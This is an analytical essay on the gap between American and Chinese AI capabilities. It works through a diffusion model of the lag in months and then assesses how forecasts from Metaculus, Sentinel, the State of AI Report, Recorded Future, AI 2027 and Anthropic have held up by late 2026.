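A lag that stays constant in months can become a much larger gap in capability, as a scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies whether two rival countries could agree to pause AI development. His capability scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his scenario, the leader at full speed needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1 and spends about 15 of them on the first half. His equations imply that a constant six-month lag would be a capability gap of 0.06 at the start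 and about 0.71 at the end, or 12 times as much.

The same paper also gives a reason why the lag might not grow without limit. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning everything it picks up from the leader. It has more to pick up when the leader is further ahead.

In the simplest version, the leader's capability grows by *ν* a month and the follower's own research adds *a* a month. The capability gap is *G*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of it every month. The gap then changes at the rate

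$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \nu - a - \delta G$$

If the gap is small, the leader pulls away. As the gap grows, so does the amount that diffusion closes, until the two countries advance at the same speed. The gap then settles at

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

Gan expresses this as a difference in capability. Dividing by the leader's speed gives the lag in months:

$$\text{steady lag} = \frac{G^*}{\nu} = \frac{1}{\delta}\left(1 - \frac{a}{\nu}\right)$$

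The lag can't exceed 1/*δ*, however fast the leader moves. Gan's main example uses a *δ* of 10.6 per cent a month, so the limit is 9.4 months.

In a worked example, the leader gains 1 point a month, close to the American pace on the ECI, and the follower's own research adds 0.4. The gap settles at 0.6 / 0.106 = 5.7 points, or 5.7 months at the leader's pace. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. Apart from the *δ* of 10.6 per cent, the numbers are invented.

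| Case | Leader's speed *ν* | Follower's own research *a* | Share closed per month *δ* | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.4 | 10.6% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| AI doubles the leader's speed | 2 | 0.4 | 10.6% | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| AI doubles both countries' research | 2 | 0.8 | 10.6% | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| The leader moves ten times as fast | 10 | 0.4 | 10.6% | 90.6 | 9.1 |
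| The follower loses a quarter of its own research | 1 | 0.3 | 10.6% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Diffusion is half as strong | 1 | 0.4 | 5.3% | 11.3 | 11.3 |

If only the leader doubles its speed, the gap in points almost triples, but the lag in time grows by only a third because the follower has more to copy. Weaker diffusion hurts the follower more than any other change in the table.

When the leader speeds up, the lag first falls from 5.7 months to about 4.7, even though the gap in points grows from the first day. It falls because the follower is learning from much better models while passing levels that the leader reached during its slower period. The lag returns to its starting point after almost nine months, then keeps growing towards 7.5. If the real world behaves at all like this, a shrinking lag could be an early effect of American acceleration.

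Diffusion also explains why catching up with a leader that stops takes longer than the lag. In the worked case, the follower would need 8.6 months to make up a lag of 5.7 months, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Gan's main example has a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to that time, while cutting the follower's own research by a quarter, as a chip restriction might, adds 1.5. These results don't prove that secrecy works better than export controls, because the cuts differ in size. A 10 per cent cut to either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months.

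Nobody has measured *δ*. Gan chose it to fit a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, which he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His result that diffusion initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress also follows from those choices. With a constant speed and a lead of four to eight months, the share could range from 94 to 58 per cent.

The limit of 9.4 months depends on the assumption that the follower keeps closing the same share of the gap. That could change if the leader keeps its best models to itself or gets better at blocking distillation, or if the follower lacks chips. A laboratory that automates its research needs compute to run its AI researchers, and a follower may learn exactly how the system works but be unable to run enough copies. The shortage would then reduce both the follower's own research and what it can do with other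 people's.

Quick releases could favour the follower. Interconnects suggests that if self-improving systems turn out to need data from real users, laboratories that release quickly will get that data sooner. Chinese laboratories would then benefit from their short delays before release, while long testing would slow American laboratories' progress as well as their releases.

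## What forecasters expect

The most direct forecast of the lag is Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), a question about the length of the American lead on 1 January 2027. Metaculus is a website that collects predictions from volunteers and later scores them. The question opened in June 2025, and 101 people had answered by late October. Their median forecasts were 2.4 months on RE-Bench, 2.9 months on FrontierMath and 3.1 months in the category "Top Capabilities Benchmark".

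METR's RE-Bench tests models on open-ended problems in AI research and engineering. FrontierMath, on which Kimi K3 did badly in July 2026, tests them on research-level mathematics problems.

All three forecasts were low compared with the measured lag at the time. On 21 October 2025, China was 6.9 months behind on the ECI, measured from the release of the American model it had matched. The forecasters either expected the lag to halve within 14 months or thought it was already much shorter than the ECI showed. The second explanation is quite possible, since "three to six months" was a common public estimate that year.

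A forecast of a 3.1-month American lead on 1 January 2027 implies that, by then, a model from another country will have matched an American model released around 30 September 2026.

| Test | Forecast lead on 1 January 2027 | Release date of the American model to match |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 2.4 months | around 20 October 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 2.9 months | around 4 October 2026 |
| Top capabilities benchmark | 3.1 months | around 30 September 2026 |

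By early December, the last of these looked too low. On the fixed index that Sebastian Raschka uses, which gives some of the shortest lags, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. If nobody outside the United States releases a better model in December, the US lead at New Year will be 4.0 months on that index. On the ECI, the lead will be 6.8 months if K3.1 Pro kept up the frontier's usual pace, and 10.8 months if it scored no higher than Kimi K3.

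The answer to a question about a single day also depends partly on when models are released. During 2026 the lag on the ECI moved between 5.3 and 9.6 months as Chinese models came out and aged, so a forecaster with the right average could still miss by two months. But 3.1 months is shorter than the lowest lags of 2025 and 2026, so release timing alone doesn't explain the difference.

FrontierMath is harder to judge. In July, Kimi K3 solved about 39 per cent of the hardest tier, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. For the lag to have been 2.9 months, American models would have had to make most of that gain since mid-April. That would be very fast, but not impossible, because American models made some unusually large jumps in April.

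The RE-Bench forecast is the oddest of the three because it has the shortest American lead. METR found in early 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was weakest on the kind of work RE-Bench tests, so one would expect the lead to be longest here. January's lead also can't be measured until someone runs the newest Chinese models on RE-Bench.

The phrase "rest of the world" matters too, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in late October 2026. Anyone who counted the model as British would find no American lead on that index. In August, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, gave a 9.6 per cent chance (range 5 to 15) that a Google DeepMind model would be among the top three on the ECI at the end of the year. Gemini's October result doesn't settle that forecast, because it is on a different index,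 but it makes 9.6 per cent look low.

### How well people forecast benchmarks

A lag can be easier to forecast than the level of AI. In Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), 13 forecasters gave a median date of 31 March 2027 for an AI reaching that score on RE-Bench. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from September 2026 to October 2027, more than 13 months. The question opened on the same day as the one about the American lead. Someone this unsure about the date could still be fairly confident about the lag, because faster progress everywhere would bring both countries to the score sooner.

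Forecasts of AI performance have been too high on some tests and too low on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for the end of 2025, but the best score was 81 per cent. Some forecasters had reasoned that laboratories work especially hard on that test. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, progress was faster than most forecasters had expected. These errors largely cancel out in a forecast of the lag if forecasters misjudge both countries in the same way. But if they overrate what a Chinese laboratory can do with few chips, for example, their forecast of the lag will be wrong too.

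### Open models at the level of Mythos

A forecast of when other developers will match an existing American model is also a forecast of the lag, because the American model's date is already known. Nuño Sempere (2026), who publishes Sentinel's weekly report, gave one on 13 April, days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and limited access to it because of its hacking abilities. Sentinel's forecasters expected an open model with Mythos's capabilities, on average, by 15 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028.

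The central date is about eight months after the announcement, slightly longer than Epoch's seven-month average lag for China. The range runs from just over a month after the announcement, which would have been the shortest lag in years, to more than two years, which would have been the longest on record.

The eight-month lag is counted from April, when the public couldn't use Mythos. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Sentinel later treated as being at a similar level. If the lag is counted from that date, the same forecast puts it at 6.2 months.

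Whether the forecast came true depends on what "Mythos-level" means. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which is newer than Fable 5, on 4 November. By that measure, an open model reached Mythos level almost six weeks before the central date. Mythos was famous for hacking, however, and the evidence on cybersecurity suggests that open models were still behind. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in the autumn, was at the level American models had reached in January or February, before Mythos. K3.1 Pro would have had to make a large jump in cybersecurity to meet this stricter definition.

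Open models can also fall short of a forecast because a laboratory delays publishing the weights. In August, Sentinel reported that a Chinese open-source company was delaying the release of its weights for the first time, because of cyber risks.

At least one forecast in April was for a lag longer than eight months. The Century Report (2026), a newsletter, quotes a speaker who said that Mythos was "not a special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within a few months. He expected Chinese open-weight models with the same capabilities "a year to a year and a half later". If "a few months" means three, that puts the Chinese models between July 2027 and January 2028, at least 15 months after Mythos. Sentinel's range includes those dates, but its central estimate is much earlier. The speaker's forecast is also the clearest example of a prediction that China's lag would be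 longer than usual. If K3.1 Pro counts as Mythos-level, his forecast was at least eight months too late. He may still be right if a Mythos-level model has to match Mythos at hacking.

### A 73 per cent chance by March 2027

In the summer of 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 73 per cent chance, with a range of 65 to 80, that at least one Chinese model would reach "Fable-level", a score of 160 or more on the ECI, by March 2027. A reader quotes the forecast in a discussion at Sentinel. This narrower question is better than the one from April because it names a score and counts closed Chinese models as well as open ones.

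The first released American model above 160 was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April 2026, 11.2 months before the end of March 2027. So the forecasters gave a 27 per cent chance that China would need more than 11 months to reach this level. No lag on the ECI has been that long since GPT-4, so a 73 per cent chance of China reaching it by the end of March is less optimistic than it sounds.

The reader asked whether the forecasters had moved their estimates back since April, from December to March. They hadn't necessarily. The April date was a central estimate, while March 2027 was a date by which they thought success was fairly likely. A rough calculation makes the two comparable. Suppose a Chinese model has the same chance *h* of reaching 160 in every month that it hasn't happened yet. The probability that it has happened after *t* months is then

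$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-ht}$$

The 73 per cent figure determines *h*, and the formula then gives the date at which the probability reaches 50 per cent. The table counts time from 1 August 2026 to 31 March 2027.

| Chance by 31 March 2027 | Even odds by | Lag behind GPT-5.5 Pro on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 8 January 2027 | 8.5 months |
| 73% | 7 December 2026 | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 13 November 2026 | 6.7 months |

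Assuming an equal chance every month is unrealistic, because a country's best score jumps on release days and doesn't change between them. Still, the result of 7.5 months is close to April's eight, and both are close to Epoch's average. On this reading, the forecasters expected the lag to stay about the same, with a serious risk that it would grow.

Kimi K3 brought China to 157.3 points in July. Epoch AI measured the frontier's pace at 14 points a year. At that pace, China would gain the remaining 2.7 points in a little over two months and reach 160 in late September. The 73 per cent probability of China reaching 160 by March therefore seems low.

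Sempere was cautious because of chips. He told the reader that Chinese developers would reach the score "by default, if lines continue", but might not have enough chips to continue the trend. That concern became more serious in November, when the US government restricted rented computing. But K3.1 Pro, the model most likely to reach that score, came out 11 days before the rule, so the rule couldn't stop it.

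If K3.1 Pro scores at least 160, it will have reached that level 6.4 months after GPT-5.5 Pro. If it falls short, another Chinese laboratory has until the end of March to reach 160. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 would be an obvious candidate, but chip restrictions may push its release past that date. A "yes" would be consistent with a steady or a growing lag, depending on the month it came, whereas a "no" would clearly show that the lag had grown. Because Epoch refits the index, a model that scores a fraction of a point too low at release could also reach the threshold months later.

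China could also catch up if the US paused AI development. In August, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 5.2 per cent chance (range 2 to 10) that the US Senate would succeed in pausing American AI development before 2029 without a treaty with China, and a 19 per cent chance (range 12 to 30) with one. A treaty would presumably bind China as well, so a pause without one would shorten the lag more, but the forecasters think it less likely. These figures exclude pauses by individual companies.

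### A Chinese model at the top of a leaderboard

The State of AI Report, an industry survey, makes predictions each autumn and grades them a year later. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena (now Arena) or Artificial Analysis. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this as a "hit" because Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's web development ranking in July.

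That grade is generous by the report's own standard. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, written before the grading, says that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". A winning result had to cover broad capability, survive routine leaderboard updates and be strong enough to change what practitioners think. K3's lead met the wording of the prediction, which mentions only "a major leaderboard". But K3 was ninth in Arena's general text ranking and third on Artificial Analysis's index, so it missed the stricter test. State of AI Report acknowledged in its grading that the lead was on one task and was neither general nor sustained.

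The original reasoning started from DeepSeek's R1, which in DeepSeek's own paper scored 79.8 per cent to o1's 79.2 on a mathematics competition, 97.3 to 96.4 on a second mathematics test and 49.2 to 48.9 on SWE-bench Verified. State of AI Report argued that with margins this thin, a Chinese laboratory would only have to release a strong model shortly before the Americans released theirs to overtake them.

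The software figure is weak evidence. R1 scored 25.4 per cent when CAISI ran it on SWE-bench Verified, about half the score DeepSeek reported. Different set-ups could explain much of the difference, but a margin of 0.3 points means little when the set-up can change the score by more than 20 points.

The argument about timing also treats points as if they were months. To lead a broad leaderboard, China would need its lag to fall to zero for at least a day. On the ECI, the lag's low values in 2025 and 2026 were between 4.0 and 7.6 months, which is too much for good timing to make up. The argument works better for narrow boards such as web design, where the lag was already short and one good release could take first place.

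State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 per cent. Its record on Chinese and open models looks better. It predicted in 2018 that a laboratory in China would make a significant breakthrough, and in 2024 that an open alternative would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and it graded both as hits. But such predictions are much easier to get right than a figure in months, because a success in any one laboratory or on any one leaderboard is enough.

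None of the report's nine new predictions for 2027 is about a Chinese lead, but one is relevant to the lag. The report predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading laboratory. If a rival country stole them, it could immediately have a copy of the leader's model without having learned how to make the next one.

### Recorded Future's outlook to 2030

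In 2017, China's government set targets for Chinese AI to catch up with advanced levels by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Recorded Future judged in May 2025 that China was "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030. It expected China to be at least a close second, with models that might lead at times or in some sectors.

Recorded Future considers a lasting Chinese lead "unlikely" and a narrowing of the gap "likely". It follows the vocabulary of American intelligence agencies, in which "unlikely" means a probability of 20 to 45 per cent and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. The forecast therefore leaves at least a one-in-five chance of a lasting Chinese lead.

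Recorded Future expected the gap between models to narrow by 2030, but it also expected the gap in computing power to keep widening if planned American investments went ahead. These two predictions are hard to reconcile. It cites estimates of 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.8 million in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of three to one. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 14 a year, the rough formula that converts a compute shortage into a lag gives five months for that ratio and eight months if it doubles to six to one.

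The gap between models can therefore narrow only if other factors help China more than its disadvantage in chips hurts it. Recorded Future names innovative methods, espionage and universities that train more researchers at home. There is some evidence for the last of these. Of 201 members of DeepSeek's research team, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. It is much less clear that a better supply of researchers could outweigh a doubling of the compute gap.

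The company estimated that China's chip industry was at least five years behind TSMC and doubted that China could build and scale up its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines by 2030. These machines print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. Huawei had doubled the share of usable chips it got from each silicon wafer from 20 to 40 per cent, but the industry standard was 60 per cent.

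However, Recorded Future also cites a March 2025 report that Chinese data centres were using only about a fifth of their capacity, which is evidence against a simple shortage. Many were badly built or too remote from users for the computing that reasoning models need. China's problem was therefore partly that it had the wrong chips in the wrong places, and better planning could improve that faster than new lithography machines could.

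The narrowing that Recorded Future reported in early 2025 was also less clear than its summary suggests. In its table of Arena scores, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 125 points in January 2024 to 24 in January 2025, when R1 came out. By March it had widened to 49. In January, R1 matched an American score from September 2024, a lag of four months. R1 was still China's best model in March, so the lag had grown to six months.

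Several of the premises could fail. The forecast assumes that the United States keeps up its pace, and Recorded Future lists threats to that, including cuts to public science funding, fewer foreign students, tariffs and a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It also names technical surprises that could help either side, such as a new architecture or a way around the shortage of training data. Only the first year and a half of the forecast can be checked so far. The lag on the ECI was about the same in mid-2026 as in 2025, so the expected narrowing hasn't shown up there yet, though it could still happen by 2030.

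### When AI does the research

AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. Its American and foreign rivals, including China's leading company, DeepCent, are three to nine months behind. The range isn't an estimate of China's lag in particular, although China's actual lag in 2025 and 2026 was mostly within it.

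In the AI 2027 scenario, China is falling behind by 2026, largely for lack of compute. The government sends all newly made or smuggled AI chips to one data centre, which ends up with 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, about as much as a single top American laboratory. That should bring China's national project close to OpenBrain in hardware. But in 2027 OpenBrain automates coding, its AI systems increasingly take over the research, and China falls behind in software instead. China then steals the weights of OpenBrain's model.

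The scenario is a forecast that the gap will widen, except when theft narrows it. Its main premise is that the leader's AI will speed up research before the follower has comparable AI.

Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, two of AI 2027's authors, came 16th and 41st among 413 entrants in a forecasting contest about 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did worst on RE-Bench, a test of AI research, where both predicted faster progress than happened. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses RE-Bench in one of its two methods for dating the first superhuman coder, an AI that does everything the best engineers do but faster and more cheaply. The method estimates when models will get close to the top of RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to get from there to real work. If models reach that point later than assumed, the forecast dates for the superhuman coder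 and the milestones that follow it also move back.

Several readers had objected that the scenario underrates China's energy supply and its researchers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replies that energy is useful only once there are chips to power, and that the United States can probably find enough electricity for 2027 and 2028. But it adds that if AI doesn't start to accelerate its own development until the 2030s, "then we agree China will be in a strong position". By then China could have had time to build its own chip industry.

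Other forecasters put the decisive years close to that boundary. In April 2026, Sempere reported that the Sentinel group's median date for superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, was 2031. (The report first gave 2039, which he corrected a week later.) The group's range ran from 2028 to 2050, assuming no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe. Superintelligence would come some time after the acceleration begins, so a median of 2031 fits an acceleration in the late 2020s. The later half of the range fits the concession better. A forecaster could therefore accept all the reasoning about chips and still expect China to catch up if they expected slower AI progress.

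### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* is a policy argument as well as a forecast. It says that democracies have a "substantial lead" in compute because of American and allied innovation and US export controls, but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. Anthropic thinks the task now is largely to avoid "squandering" the advantage. If so, whether the lag grows or shrinks by 2028 would depend mainly on American policy.

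Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its closed models compete with cheap Chinese ones, so controls that hold back those competitors would help its business, regardless of their effect on democracy. It also accuses several of the same companies of distilling Claude. People with no such stake, including Sempere, also think chips could decide the outcome, so Anthropic's interest isn't a reason to dismiss the argument. But the argument doesn't include a lag in months, and a phrase like "not far behind" would be hard to prove wrong in 2028.

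The measured lag is awkward for both sides of this debate. If compute is the most important ingredient and the United States has much more of it, China should be more than about half a year behind. Anthropic can point to distillation and to chips obtained despite the controls. A critic can answer that the controls have mattered less than claimed. Both explanations fit a steady lag, but the first large models trained under the restrictions of November 2026 should help to distinguish between them.

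### The forecasts so far

The table sorts the forecasts by direction. "Steady" means a lag of about seven or eight months. Anthropic's scenarios aren't in the table because their direction depends on policy.

| Direction | Forecast | Main premise | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Metaculus: an American lead of 2.4 to 3.1 months on 1 January 2027 | none given | probably too short on general tests |
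| Narrowing | State of AI Report: a Chinese laboratory leads a major leaderboard | scores are so close that timing decides | right for web design, wrong for general ability |
| Narrowing | Recorded Future: a closer race by 2030, but no lasting Chinese lead | better methods offset fewer chips | no clear narrowing yet |
| Steady | Sempere: an open model at Mythos's level by 15 December 2026 | none given | early on one general index, apparently unmet in cybersecurity |
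| Steady | Sentinel: 73% for a Chinese model at 160 on the ECI by March 2027 | the trend continues if there are enough chips | open, and K3.1 Pro may have met it |
| Widening | The Century Report's speaker: Chinese open models 12 to 18 months after Mythos's other rivals | none given | too slow on one general index, open in cybersecurity |
| Widening | AI 2027: China falls behind until it steals a model | too little compute, then automated research in America | no clear widening on the ECI by September |

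The forecasts of narrowing all date from 2025, when R1 was still recent. The two forecasts of a steady lag date from 2026, after a year in which the lag rose and fell with no overall trend. Later forecasters had more data, so their advantage doesn't prove better judgement. But an eight-month lag was already a reasonable guess in October 2025, when Epoch's scores showed a lag of almost seven months and no new Chinese model had moved the frontier since July.

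Forecasts that the gap will widen are harder to score because the events behind them are recent or haven't happened. Kyle Chan expects the limits on rented chips to widen the gap at first, but this can't be tested until 2027, when the first models to show such an effect would be due. Sentinel's question closes too early to capture much of that effect, since a Chinese laboratory can still reach 160 with a model it trained before the limits began.
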